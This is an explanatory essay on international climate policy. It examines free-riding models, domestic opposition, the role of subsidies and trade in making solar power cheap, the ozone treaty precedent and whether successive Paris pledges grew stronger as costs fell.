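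This doesn't make the politics easier right away. Suppose replacing a coal plant with solar power saves customers 10 and destroys a plant worth 6 to its owner. The country gains 4, but the owner loses 6 and so has reason to fight the change, while each customer may hardly notice their share of the 10. Colgan and colleagues mention that electric utilities in the United States have fought hard to stop homeowners from selling solar power back to the grid. A substitute can therefore make restraint less costly for a country while increasing the losses of the people best able to block it.

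They also point to behaviour that free-riding doesn't explain. A free-rider wants other countries to cut emissions because it shares the benefit. Saudi Arabia has worked to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5 °C limit, which makes sense only if it wants to stop other countries from cutting, because their cuts would reduce the value of its oil. Looking for this kind of obstruction can test the free-riding explanation for big fuel exporters, but most countries import fossil fuels and have no such reason to obstruct others.

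### Acting alone and still doing too little

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action imply neither of the two things Aklin and Mildenberger looked for. If that is right, failing to find them is not evidence about whether free-riding matters.

The earlier example in which ten states choose how deeply to cut shows why. Each unit of cuts brings every state a benefit of 1, and the marginal cost equals the number of units a state has cut. Without a treaty, each state cuts 1 unit and stops, because any further cut would cost it more than the 1 it gets back. It does this whatever the other nine do, because their cuts change neither its costs nor its benefit from cutting more. The model therefore predicts that governments will act without a treaty and take no notice of one another. They are still free-riding, because under full cooperation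 each would cut 10 units.

Other versions of the model give different answers. If extra cuts become less valuable as the total grows, a state should do less when others do more. In the repeated game with a trigger strategy, it should keep cutting only while others do. None of these versions requires states to do nothing. In *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, Chen and Zeckhauser (2016) likewise expect "significant under-provision", rather than no provision, without a central authority.

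In the same example, suppose each unit of cuts also brings the state that makes it benefits worth 4, from cleaner air and reduced fuel imports. Acting alone, each state now cuts 5 units instead of 1. But full cooperation would now require 14 units per state, so each still falls short by 9, which are the cuts it would make only for the other states' sake.

The shortfall disappears only when states cut all their emissions on their own. If each state starts with 12 units of emissions, a national benefit of 11 per unit is enough for it to cut all 12 alone. For unilateral deployment to replace cooperation entirely, national motives would therefore have to justify the last and most expensive cuts, such as those in steel or aviation, as well as the solar farms that already pay for themselves.

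The reply succeeds as a point of logic. Early carbon taxes and other unilateral policies count against the claim that governments do nothing until a treaty binds them, but they don't show that governments do as much as they would under full cooperation. However, the reply also leaves the free-riding account hard to test, because that account allows states to match, ignore or offset one another's policies. This supports the more cautious of Aklin and Mildenberger's claims. They answered the same year with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), and the title strongly suggests that they hadn't changed their minds.

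The two accounts can both be true. A government might lose a fight with its coal industry and still be glad that other countries are cutting emissions.

### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

One way forward is to look for something that only free-riding predicts. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, start from the fact that a large country keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts. (Their lead author is the economist Robert Schmidt, not the Schmidt who wrote with Sewerin about technology and Paris.) In their model, countries differ only in population, and a government that cares only about its own people sets its carbon price at

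carbon price in country i = population of country i × marginal benefit per person of one more unit of cuts worldwide.

The last term is the same everywhere, so carbon prices should rise in proportion to population. China has about 130 times as many people as Sweden and, other things being equal, should have a carbon price about 130 times as high. But Sweden has one of the highest carbon taxes in the world. In the model, a government that cared about everyone on Earth would ignore its own country's population when setting a carbon price.

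Schmidt and colleagues compared carbon prices across countries in 2020. After adjusting for income per person, expected climate damage and other differences, they found no evidence that countries with larger populations had higher prices. They conclude that something other than free-riding probably better explains weak policies. They also cite a survey of experts from the UNFCCC and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, who generally rated opposition from special interest groups as the most important obstacle and mentioned free-riding less often than most other obstacles.

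The test's reliance on carbon prices is a weakness for clean energy, because a government that uses subsidies and state-owned power companies can build a great deal with a low carbon price or none. Strong lobbying could also hide a modest effect of size. The result makes it less likely that free-riding is the main cause of weak policy, but it could still be one of several causes.

Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tested whether countries do less when others do more, and found that they tend to do more. He used climate laws from 200 jurisdictions between 1990 and 2024 and two indices of how strict climate and environmental policies are. When other countries' average score rose by one point, a country's own score was about 0.8 to 1.0 points higher the next year.

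Countries could move together like this without responding to one another. A worldwide fall in solar prices would encourage all of them to pass stronger laws at about the same time, and Melnick's adjustment for trends would only partly remove this effect. He describes the results as correlations rather than proof of cause.

American elections offer a somewhat cleaner test. If countries offset one another's efforts, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump won in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden won in 2020. Melnick found a small drop after Trump's victory that could easily be random. After Biden's, the probability that a country adopted a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average probability of about 12% over the whole period. The comparison uses about four years on either side of the election, so other factors could explain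 the result, although Melnick reports that it remains when he accounts for events such as the pandemic.

He explains the pattern with a model in which governments don't know whether a green economy will pay off. When one country adopts a costly policy, others infer that it has good reason to expect success, which makes them more willing to act. But the first country's emissions cuts also reduce the value of further cuts, which tempts others to free-ride. Which effect is stronger depends on how optimistic a government is and how risky it thinks the investment is.

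If Melnick is right, Aklin and Mildenberger go too far in saying that governments act regardless of what others do. Ordinary citizens also pay some attention to other countries. In survey experiments in China and the United States, *Domestic provision of global public goods* found that people were more supportive of further action at home when they learned that other countries were cutting emissions. Learning that others were polluting more didn't always make them want to retaliate. Melnick's test can't answer Kennard and Schnakenberg's point about doing too little because, as he notes, showing that countries do too little would require an estimate of how much they ought to do.

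### China

China, which dominates the world totals, added very roughly 330 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity and 120 GW of wind in 2025, based on figures in *IRENA*, a TaiyangNews report on the cost study by Dardour and colleagues.

Industrial policy explains much of this. A 2005 law required Chinese grid companies to buy renewable electricity, and in October 2010 the government named new energy as one of seven "strategic emerging industries" to develop. Chinese factories were then selling most of their solar panels abroad, many to Germany, where subsidies supported demand. China did not set a nationwide subsidised price for solar electricity until 2011, as European governments were cutting their own support. By 2022, China's share of every main stage of panel manufacturing was above 80%, according to the International Energy Agency.

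Air pollution gave China's government another reason to act. In September 2013, after a winter of severe smog in Beijing, it ordered a cut of about 25% in fine-particle pollution around the capital by 2017 and barred most new coal power plants in three heavily populated regions. Fourteen months later, in a joint announcement with the United States, China first said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The order of events suggests that smog, more than diplomacy, drove the early limits on coal. But diplomacy was already under way, since China had announced a target for emissions per unit of economic output shortly before the 2009 Copenhagen conference.

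China could have cleaned its air with fewer solar panels. It widely fitted coal plants with filters, which remove most of the particles but none of the carbon dioxide. The 2013 restrictions also allowed companies to build coal plants in other regions.

Industrial policy explains the growth of solar power better than dependence on imported fuel does. China imports more than 70% of its crude oil but mines most of its own coal, which is the fuel its solar farms mainly replace. Electric cars do much more to reduce oil imports. Industrial policy also explains why China built more panel factories than the market needed.

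China's size probably doesn't explain its lead in clean energy, although the free-riding model would suggest it does. India has slightly more people, yet renewables saved it $18 billion in fossil fuel costs in 2025, compared with $177 billion for China. TaiyangNews reports that these savings closely follow installed capacity. India is poorer, which accounts for some of the difference, but a tenfold gap between two countries of similar population suggests a cause other than the share of climate benefits each one keeps.

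A single solar farm can serve industrial, health and climate goals at once, so installation figures can't show how much each motive mattered. China's record does show that a government can build clean energy on an enormous scale without a treaty requiring it. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because China kept building coal plants at the same time.

### Pakistan

Private buyers led Pakistan's move to solar. The country imported 17 GW of solar equipment in 2024, twice as much as the year before, which made it the world's third-largest importer of panels, according to a joint report by the finance and climate ministries summarised in Geo News' *Pakistan becomes world's third-largest importer of solar panels* (2026). All the power plants on the national grid have a combined capacity of about 46 GW, although a gigawatt of panels produces much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt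 of gas plants.

The ministries put the surge down to high electricity tariffs. Syed Asad Ali Shah likewise writes in a Geo News opinion article, *Pakistan's solar revolt* (2026), that households, farmers and businesses are driving the change, rather than government policy or climate targets. The government has had to catch up. In November 2026, The Express Tribune's *Pakistan seeks financing for household solar revolution* (2026) reported a minister as saying that households had in effect created a decentralised power system.

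This resembles the case in the ten-state model where abating costs 0.9 and every state acts without a treaty. But a household, unlike a country, compares the cost of panels with its electricity bill, which includes the cost of power lines and payments that Pakistan owes to power plants whether or not they run. A family that buys less from the grid pays less toward those costs, but the country still has to cover them. Panels can therefore save a family much more than they save the country.

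The Friday Times' *Pakistan's Solar Boom Is Moving Faster Than Its Power Grid* (2026) describes how the grid's fixed costs are spread over fewer people as more customers generate their own power. If a grid has fixed costs of 100 and sells 100 units of electricity, each unit has to cover 1. If panel owners buy 25 fewer units, each remaining unit has to cover 1.33, which raises the tariff and gives more customers a reason to buy panels. People who rent their homes or can't afford panels are left paying the higher tariff.

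This is the sort of domestic conflict that Aklin and Mildenberger have in mind, although poorer customers and a government that owes money to power plants can lose as well as coal companies. The Pakistani case is good evidence that people will adopt a cheap enough substitute without any international agreement. It is weaker evidence about why states act, because the state didn't make most of the decisions. The low price also came from abroad, so Pakistani buyers depended on earlier choices by China and others, though they didn't need to cooperate with them.

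### Imported fuel and the Strait of Hormuz

Energy security, meaning a dependable supply of affordable energy, became a more urgent reason to build renewables in early 2026, when the Strait of Hormuz closed temporarily. Much of the oil and gas exported from the Persian Gulf passes through the strait. A country that makes more of its own electricity from sunlight is less exposed to such a disruption whether or not its neighbours do the same, so it keeps most of the benefit.

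International bodies adopted this argument quickly. Francesco La Camera, who heads IRENA, said the crisis had shown that expanding renewables is "a strategic investment in resilience and competitiveness". The agency estimates that renewables avoided $480 billion in fossil fuel costs worldwide in 2025. But his remarks are not evidence of why any particular government bought renewables.

Reports from Pakistan are closer to evidence of buyers' motives. Annual inflation reached 11.7% in May 2026, the highest rate in almost two years, and China Economic Net's *Pakistan's Energy Shock Revives Push for Solar and EV Transition* (2026) linked renewed worries about prices to the latest rise in fuel costs. Pakistan Today's *Pakistan fuel prices drive solar and EV shift* (2026) reported growing interest in rooftop panels and electric vehicles as alternatives to imported fuel. The shock came too late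 to explain the surge in panel imports in 2024, and at most gave people another reason to keep buying.

Governments' statements after a fuel crisis are weak evidence of their motives. Security is a popular justification at such times, even for a solar programme that officials had planned years earlier for the sake of jobs or the climate.

Energy security also favours any fuel a country can produce at home, including coal. A sunny country that imports gas and has no coal mines has good reason to build solar farms when a strait closes. A country with large coal reserves may also burn more coal, which makes it less vulnerable to the next closure but raises its emissions.

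## The view that policy and cooperation made the substitutes cheap

Pakistani families could buy cheap solar panels in 2024 because other people had bought expensive ones years earlier, usually with public money. On a third view of the years since 2010, the main fact about falling costs is that some states paid for solar and wind power while both were still a bad deal, and low prices followed. If that's right, restraint didn't have to wait for cheap substitutes, since some states acted earlier and brought the prices down.

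The evidence that government policy brought costs down is fairly good, at least for solar. That evidence doesn't show whether international cooperation also lowered them, because a state can subsidise panels without consulting other states.

### From American laboratories to Chinese factories

Solar power took about sixty years to become cheap. Nemet (2019) traces this history in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, drawing partly on interviews with 75 people in 18 countries. An American corporate laboratory produced the first commercially usable cell in 1954. In the 1970s the US government funded a large research programme and bought panels itself. Japanese electronics companies sold cells for small niche uses in the 1980s, and in 1994 Japan launched the first major subsidy for rooftop panels, a rebate that shrank on a fixed schedule. Germany introduced guaranteed prices in 2000. Chinese entrepreneurs,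 almost all of whom had trained in Australia, then built factories large enough to make a gigawatt of panels a year, and from 2013 China was also the biggest buyer.

Germany supported renewable electricity before it was cheap. According to *Three decades of renewable electricity policy in Germany*, the government funded only research for about fifteen years after 1974. The first feed-in law, which guaranteed producers a price for each kilowatt hour they fed into the grid, took effect in 1991. That price was 90% of the average retail price of electricity, far too little to cover the cost of solar power, and the law had no measurable effect on solar use.

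The Social Democrats and Greens, who took office in 1998, replaced it in April 2000. *Compulsive Policy Making* (Hoppmann et al., 2014) describes the new terms. Grid companies had to buy solar electricity at 51 euro cents per kilowatt hour for twenty years, and consumers covered the extra cost through their bills. The rate for new plants would fall by 5% a year from 2002, because lawmakers expected the technology to get cheaper as the industry grew. To calm fears about electricity prices, they limited the scheme to 350 megawatts. They raised the limit to 1,000 megawatts in 2002 and abolished it at the end of 2003.

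Germany had 435 megawatts of solar capacity at that point, almost 6,000 five years later and 24,678 at the end of 2011. The price of a complete solar installation fell from €6 per watt in 2002 to €4.30 in 2008 and €2.05 at the end of 2011. The yearly cost to consumers, above the market value of the electricity, rose from €19 million in 2000 to €6.8 billion in 2011. Much of that money went to older plants. A household that put panels on its roof in 2004 could keep a rate of up to 57.4 cents for twenty years, so Germans went on paying for the expensive early panels long after new ones had become cheap.

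### What made the modules cheaper

The order of events suggests that subsidies lowered costs but doesn't prove it, since costs might have fallen anyway. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, tried to do better than a learning rate by working out what changed inside the factory. They wrote the cost of a module as an equation, which in simplified form is

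cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per module × share of output that isn't faulty).

They then filled it in for three years, using 2015 dollars.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module cost per watt | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Share of sunlight converted to electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Thickness of the silicon, in thousandths of a millimetre | 500 | 300 | 180 |
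| Typical factory output per year, in megawatts | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |

It is hard to divide the fall among these changes because their effects overlap. Thinner silicon, for example, saves less money once silicon is cheap. To make the contributions add up to the total, Kavlak and colleagues multiplied a representative cost for the period by the logarithm of the ratio by which each variable changed. Better conversion efficiency spreads every cost over more watts. The representative cost between 1980 and 2001 was about $12.30 per watt, so conversion efficiency contributed roughly 12.3 × ln(13 ÷ 8), or $6 of the $25 fall in cost per watt.

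No single change dominated over the whole period. Higher conversion efficiency accounted for 23% of the fall, cheaper materials other than silicon for 21%, cheaper silicon for 16% and using less silicon for 14%. Larger wafers and larger factories accounted for 11% each. After 2001, larger factories accounted for 36% of the fall.

Kavlak and colleagues also sorted the changes by the kind of activity behind them. They attribute 59% of the fall in cost to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning by doing, which they define narrowly as small improvements from routine production. To estimate the effect of policies that create a market, such as feed-in tariffs, they count all of the scale and learning effects and half of the research effect, assuming that companies did half of the research in response to growing demand. This gives about 60%. If private research had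 achieved nothing, the figure would be roughly a third.

The 60% is probably too high an estimate of what subsidies did. It includes every gain from a growing market, as if policy had caused them all, although Nemet lists niche markets that didn't depend on policy among the things that helped solar. Some gains also came from outside the industry, particularly from computer chip makers. Solar companies used their rejected silicon until the mid-2000s. Kavlak and colleagues put such outside gains at no more than 23%. But the 60% leaves out research that governments funded directly. Adding it would bring the share that policy could have influenced close to 90%.

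Nearly nine-tenths of the dollar fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012 had happened by 2001, before the German tariff could have had much effect. In percentage terms, though, costs fell by about 9% a year between 1980 and 2001 and by about 11% a year between 2001 and 2012, so the feed-in tariffs coincided with a modest acceleration of a decline that was already two decades old. Each dollar of the later fall also mattered more to buyers, because the fall from $29 to $4 still left solar power very expensive, while the fall from $4 to $1 brought it within reach of ordinary electricity prices in sunny places.

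Batteries fit this view less well. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) applied the same method to the small lithium-ion cells common in electronics, whose cost fell from about $810 per kilowatt hour of storage in the late 1990s to about $210 in the early 2010s. They attribute 54% of the fall to research and development, nearly 30% to scale and 2% to learning by doing. Ziegler told MIT News that research remained the biggest contributor well after the batteries went on sale. Governments funded part of this research, and some subsidised electric cars. But much of the demand in those years came from phones, laptops and other portable devices, which people didn't buy to help the climate. Climate policy may have done more to lower battery costs since then, as electric cars and grid storage have grown.

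### How manufacturers responded to subsidies

Kavlak and colleagues couldn't observe what companies would have done without subsidies. Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, built a model to estimate it, using 2010 to 2015 data on 15 manufacturers that made about 70% of conventional panels. In the model, companies compete in four markets (Germany, Japan, the United States and everywhere else) and decide whether to pay to raise their panels' conversion efficiency, which saves materials and so lowers the cost of each panel. An improvement costs a company about $109 million, which is worth spending only if it expects to sell a lot of panels. Subsidies to buyers therefore give manufacturers a reason to innovate.

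Gerarden estimates that without any subsidies to buyers, customers would have installed 51% less solar capacity over those six years, even if production costs had been the same. When he also accounts for companies innovating less in a smaller market, the reduction grows to 78%, and panel prices would have fallen only about a third as much as they did.

The second figure is much less certain than the first. Conversion efficiency, the one kind of innovation Gerarden could measure, explains between 3% and 32% of the fall in production costs. He reaches 78% by assuming that subsidies lowered all other costs in the same proportion, and he calls the result "somewhat speculative". Allowing for innovation raises the estimated benefits of the subsidies by about 4% when he counts only the measured improvements, but more than doubles them when he adds the assumption. The model is good evidence that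 subsidies made the market much larger, and some evidence that they made panels cheaper.

Gerarden also asked who gained from the innovation that German subsidies set off. Of the extra solar capacity that buyers installed because of this innovation, 86% was outside Germany. This share is probably more reliable than the 78%, since it depends mainly on where people bought panels and less on how far costs fell.

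### Kyoto, Paris and the trade in panels

Countries can benefit from one another's policies without cooperating. Jessika Trancik, the MIT energy researcher who co-wrote both the module and the battery studies, compares the history to a relay race in which one country took over as another slowed down. Japan and then Germany led in installing solar power, and the lead in wind passed from the United States to Germany and then China. She adds that the effort "was not coordinated". International cooperation could still have contributed through Kyoto-era emission targets, the Paris Agreement or trade.

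A government that only wanted to meet a Kyoto target would hardly have chosen solar panels, although the timing fits. The German tariff came a little over two years after states adopted the protocol in December 1997. Coal power releases roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt hour, so at a tariff of 51 cents per kilowatt hour, German consumers were paying more than €400 for each tonne avoided, even after subtracting the few cents that the electricity was worth. Better insulation or a switch from coal to gas would have cut emissions at a far lower cost. Solar also supplied only 0.05% of Germany's electricity in 2001.

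German politicians mostly gave other reasons. Hoppmann and his co-authors sorted 2,354 passages from interviews and more than 700 documents by the problem or opportunity each raised. The chance to build an industry and create jobs accounted for 30% of the passages before 2000 and 38% from 2000 to 2003. Supporters of the tariff also appealed to rivalry, warning that Japan and the United States were ahead in developing a solar industry. None of the 15 categories covers treaties or other countries' emissions. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers were looking for problems in the solar sector and might have passed over general remarks about Kyoto. MacroPolo, a research group that studied the Chinese economy, traces German support to worries about energy security, distrust of nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and growing environmentalism. That environmentalism surely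 included concern for the climate, which voters can have without a treaty.

Some people do see a cooperative motive. *The Birth of a Power Source*, an opinion article in Project Syndicate, describes German policy as a combination of industrial policy and willingness to carry a fair share of the European Union's carbon goals for 2050. But EU leaders agreed on those goals in 2009, so they may help explain why Germany kept paying but can't explain why it started. The American research programme of the 1970s and the Japanese rebates of 1994 also came before Kyoto.

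The Paris Agreement came too late to cause the first part of the decline. It could have contributed to the fall after 2015 if the pledges led states to build more than they otherwise would have.

Trade has the best claim of the three. Chinese companies met much of the demand that German subsidies created, using about $30 billion worth of manufacturing equipment from Europe, the United States and Japan. From 2010 to 2015 they made two-thirds of the world's panels. Without open trade, the subsidies would have paid for German factories serving only Germany, and other countries would have gained much less. This trade involved cooperation between states, since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and sold its panels under its rules. But governments wrote those rules to promote commerce, and cheap panels were a side effect that was not welcome everywhere. Solar panels later became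 the subject of trade disputes between the largest economies.

The spillovers also raise the question of why Germany paid at all. Gerarden estimates that it kept only about a seventh of the extra installations that came from its own push for innovation, and leakage like that should encourage a state to let others go first. German politicians may have paid partly because they expected Germany to keep more. Among the issues Hoppmann et al. found, competition from China appears only from 2004 on, together with the fear of harming the domestic industry. Germany did gain well over 100,000 solar jobs by 2011, many of them in installation. But if lawmakers had foreseen in 2000 that most of the factories would end up in China, they might have offered a less generous tariff, and panels might have stayed expensive for longer.

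### A forecast that reached the Paris talks

In 2015 Trancik and colleagues at MIT and Tsinghua University in Beijing took the argument to climate negotiators with an estimate of how costs would change if states carried out their pledges for the Paris talks. *Reducing emissions, improving technology* (Stauffer 2016), an article in MIT's energy magazine, describes the work. The team calculated that the pledges implied nearly five times the existing solar capacity by 2030 and about three times the wind capacity. They then used models of past improvement to forecast costs at those levels, and found that solar power would become about 50% cheaper by 2030 and wind power about 25% cheaper.

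If states spent what their pledges would have cost at 2014 prices, but bought panels as prices fell, they would get 1,210 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030 instead of 858. They could therefore raise their pledges later without spending more.

Trancik presented the results at the White House before the talks. According to Stauffer, American negotiators used the report in Paris to argue that states should revisit and strengthen their pledges every five years, and White House statements on the agreement mentioned the cycle between emission cuts and lower costs. This is MIT's own account of its influence, and the weakness of the first pledges was another obvious reason for delegates to want regular reviews. But it does show that at least one important delegation treated falling costs as something the agreement could bring about, not only as luck that made agreement easier.

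Costs then fell faster than forecast. Building a solar farm cost 70% less in 2025 than in 2015, so solar passed the 50% mark at least five years early. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* reports a 75% drop in module prices since 2017. Wind almost certainly beat its forecast too. Onshore wind averaged $33 per megawatt hour worldwide in 2025, which would be a fall of less than 25% only if the 2015 average had been below $44. The average would then have had to fall to that level from $114 in 2010, while Stauffer puts the whole fall in the cost of wind power between 2000 and 2014 at 35%.

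There are two likely reasons why the solar forecast was too cautious. States and companies built far more than the pledges implied. China alone added about 330 gigawatts in 2025, more than a third of the 858 that the whole world was supposed to have by 2030. Each doubling also seems to have saved more than the team expected. A fivefold increase is about 2.3 doublings, so a 50% fall implies a learning rate of about 26%, compared with the 34% that Dardour and colleagues now estimate for building a solar farm. (Chinese overcapacity accounts for some of the difference.)

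The outcome is better evidence that building more lowers costs than that the Paris Agreement caused the building. Costs fell as building increased, as Trancik had said they would. But her forecast was for what would happen if states met their pledges, and most of the later building went beyond those pledges. She had said this might happen because of either market forces or more ambitious policy. The Paris process deserves part of the credit if it made governments more ambitious after 2015, but little if China was mainly pursuing its industrial plans.

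### Catalytic cooperation

In *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020), Thomas Hale, one of the political scientists behind the theory of asset revaluation, argues that the free-riding account of climate change leaves out three things. Cutting emissions often brings local as well as global benefits. States, cities and companies differ greatly in how much they want to act. And action by some can make action cheaper or more attractive for those who come later. Where all three hold, the main task is to get enough early movers started, and punishing free-riders matters less.

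A variation on the ten-state model shows how this works. Suppose switching to clean power costs the first state 5, and the cost falls by 0.5 for each state that has already switched. The most eager state gains 5.1 at home from switching, and the gain falls by 0.4 from each state to the next, down to 1.5 for the most reluctant. The most eager state switches on its own because 5.1 is more than 5. The second then faces a cost of 4.5 and follows, the third faces 4 and follows, and eventually the tenth switches at a cost of 0.5. In Barrett's shipping example, where the states were all alike, eight had to move together before the rest would follow. Here the states differ enough that each one switches without a treaty or a promise from any other.

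However, the chain is fragile. If each switch lowered the cost by only 0.2, the second state would face a cost of 4.8 against a gain of 4.7, and the process would stop after one switch. If the keenest state gained 4.9 instead of 5.1, the process would never start, and all ten states would miss out because that state's gain was 0.1 less than the cost.

Hale sees a role for international institutions at these weak points. They can make joining easy by letting each participant choose its own contribution, then compare efforts, share knowledge and money, and ask for more in each round. He regards the Paris Agreement as one such institution. On this view, its weak legal duties are easier to defend, because strict ones might keep out reluctant states that would have joined in later as costs fell.

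Solar power is a good example of the sequence Hale describes, since each leading country had domestic reasons to pay and left the technology cheaper for the next. But it is weaker evidence that an institution caused the sequence, because most of it happened before the Paris Agreement and nobody organised it. Nemet asks why solar took six decades to become cheap, and thinks committed government action in several countries could make other technologies cheap sooner. Gerarden likewise concludes that governments may need to coordinate, since each has too little reason to pay for innovation that mostly helps others. If they are right, cooperation could have made panels cheap sooner, even though it played a small part in what happened.

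The theory also fits poorly with fuel exporters such as Saudi Arabia, which lose more income as other countries switch away from fossil fuels. Cheaper panels lower what these exporters would pay for clean power at home but don't replace that income.

### Which came first in the ozone case

People on both sides of this argument cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its first targets included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 a British team reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the protocol in September 1987 and at first promised only to halve CFCs over about twelve years. They later tightened it into a nearly complete ban, and every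 country has joined.

Pielke (2012), in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*, argues that companies had invented replacements for CFCs before the treaty, and that this changed the politics enough for governments to act. He concludes that cheap clean energy will have to prepare the way for climate agreements, and that negotiated targets are a poor way to get it. But he also quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called the matter a chicken-and-egg situation. She supported his argument in writing that, in many people's minds, regulation was impossible without the promise of substitutes, but she also wrote that "without regulation there could be no substitutes".

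*How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, gives nearly the opposite account. In the ten years before 1986, efforts to cut CFCs were stuck except in spray cans, where replacements were easy, and many people thought large cuts were impossible. Producers and users developed alternatives quickly only once they believed governments would take CFCs away. The treaty then allowed temporary exemptions for essential uses that still had no alternative, so governments could set a deadline without knowing how industry would meet it. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a detailed history of the negotiations, also supports the view that marketable substitutes weren't ready when governments agreed on controls.

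DuPont, the largest CFC producer, acted in ways that fit parts of both accounts. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, after the first scientific warnings, and cut the work back around 1980, when further American regulation began to seem unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and that September it endorsed international limits. In March 1988, six months after the treaty, it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. It began selling the main new refrigerant in the early 1990s.

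The replacement chemicals were known before the treaty but became products after it. DuPont knew by 1986 roughly what it would make, which probably made it more willing to accept limits, as Pielke would expect. Jehn, in a review of research on the protocol, adds that DuPont was well placed to sell the replacements once CFCs were illegal. But the replacements cost more than CFCs, and few customers would have paid extra for them while CFCs were still on sale. DuPont also let its research lapse when the threat of regulation faded and resumed it when the threat returned, which is good evidence that regulation drove the technology. Governments could act before a cheap substitute existed, but they needed some confidence that industry could produce one in time.

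Governments lowered the cost of solar by paying people to buy panels, and the cost of CFC substitutes by threatening to ban CFCs. Such a threat is harder to make credible against coal and oil. CFCs were one product among many for their producers, as Jehn notes, but fossil fuel companies have very little else to sell. Legal Planet itself had published a more cautious view in *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), which explained the weak resistance to ozone controls by the availability of substitutes and the small size of the industry. The protocol also restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. Climate negotiators can't easily copy that rule, because almost everything countries trade takes some fossil fuel to make.

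Even under the Montreal Protocol, a good substitute didn't always lead to a quick phase-out. American farmers who used methyl bromide, a poisonous gas, to sterilise soil for crops such as strawberries argued that they couldn't do without it. According to Jehn, they won an exemption for any use where a ban would cause "significant market disruption", which delayed the phase-out by several years. Research had already indicated that replacing the gas would be fairly easy, and the ban didn't cause the predicted disruption when it finally took effect.

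## Whether falling costs led states to pledge more

If cheaper substitutes make governments more willing to cut emissions, their climate pledges should have strengthened as solar and wind costs fell. States have written three rounds of nationally determined contributions (NDCs): one before the 2015 Paris conference, one mostly in 2020 and 2021, and one that began around the start of 2025. Over those ten years, the cost of building a solar farm fell by 70%.

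Pledges could also have risen for the reasons given in the other two views. A government that builds solar farms for jobs or clean air may write the expected results into its pledge. And if early pledges helped make solar power cheap, each round should have made the next one easier to strengthen. Pledges should rise under all three views, so the useful evidence is how much they rose and what governments were responding to.

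### Three rounds of pledges

Researchers estimate the warming that a round of pledges would lead to by adding up the emissions the pledges allow, assuming that governments keep up a similar effort after the last target year, and running the result through a climate model. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) does this every year in its Emissions Gap Report. The Climate Action Tracker, a project of two research institutes, makes its own estimates.

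| Pledges counted | Estimate by | Warming this century if states keep them |
|---|---|---|
| First round | Climate Action Tracker, 2018 | at least 3 °C |
| Mostly second round | UNEP, 2024 | 2.6–2.8 °C |
| Second round and early third round | UNEP, 2025 | 2.3–2.5 °C |
| Most of the third round, without the United States | UNEP, 2026 | 2.6 °C |

The two organisations use different methods, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others. Where UNEP gives a range, the lower figure includes what poorer countries have promised to do if they receive outside money.

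By August 2021, UNEP had counted new or updated pledges from 120 countries. Just under half of these pledges would lead to lower emissions in 2030 than the same country's first pledge. Together, the new or updated pledges and some targets that governments had only announced lowered the emissions expected in 2030 by about 7.5%.

Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, a Carbon Brief news article, report that 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for the third round of pledges. By September, 64 parties had submitted or announced a target for 2035. Only 13 countries, which together produce less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets, and no member of the G20 group of large economies had strengthened its own. Most governments that set a 2035 target therefore left their 2030 target unchanged. If a state plans to cut emissions by 20 million tonnes by 2030 and another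 20 million by 2035, its emissions target for 2035 is lower than its target for 2030, but it isn't planning to cut any faster.

UNEP's warming estimate fell by 0.3 °C in 2025, but UNEP (2025) attributed a third of the fall to changes in its own methods. The lead author, Anne Olhoff, attributed another 0.1 °C to commitments that the United States had made under Joe Biden, in remarks published by the newspaper Dawn (2025). That leaves about 0.1 °C for the new pledges and policies of all other countries.

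A year later the estimate went up again. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts warming at 2.6 °C if countries do all they promise, about 0.1 °C more than before. UNEP attributes the increase to the formal withdrawal of the United States from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. The 2025 report had still counted the American pledge because the withdrawal only took effect in January 2026. Olhoff thinks the change in American policy will add about 0.1 °C by the end of the century. That could account for the whole increase, but figures rounded to a tenth of a degree are too coarse to confirm it. Many more countries submitted pledges between the two reports, but those submitted in time for the first already covered 63% of global emissions.

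The top estimate of warming fell from 2.8 °C in 2024 to 2.6 °C in 2026, but half of that drop came from new methods. This suggests that the third round of pledges has lowered expected warming by roughly 0.1 °C.

The pledges also fall short of what the Paris goals require. By October 2026, about two-thirds of countries had submitted new ones. If governments carried these out in full, global emissions would fall by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035, according to UNEP's summary, which the environmental blog Desdemona Despair reprints in part in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Staying below 2 °C requires a 24% cut. UNEP's most ambitious remaining path requires a 45% cut, and even then warming would probably peak at 1.7 to 1.8 °C, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. That return also depends on removing roughly 320 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

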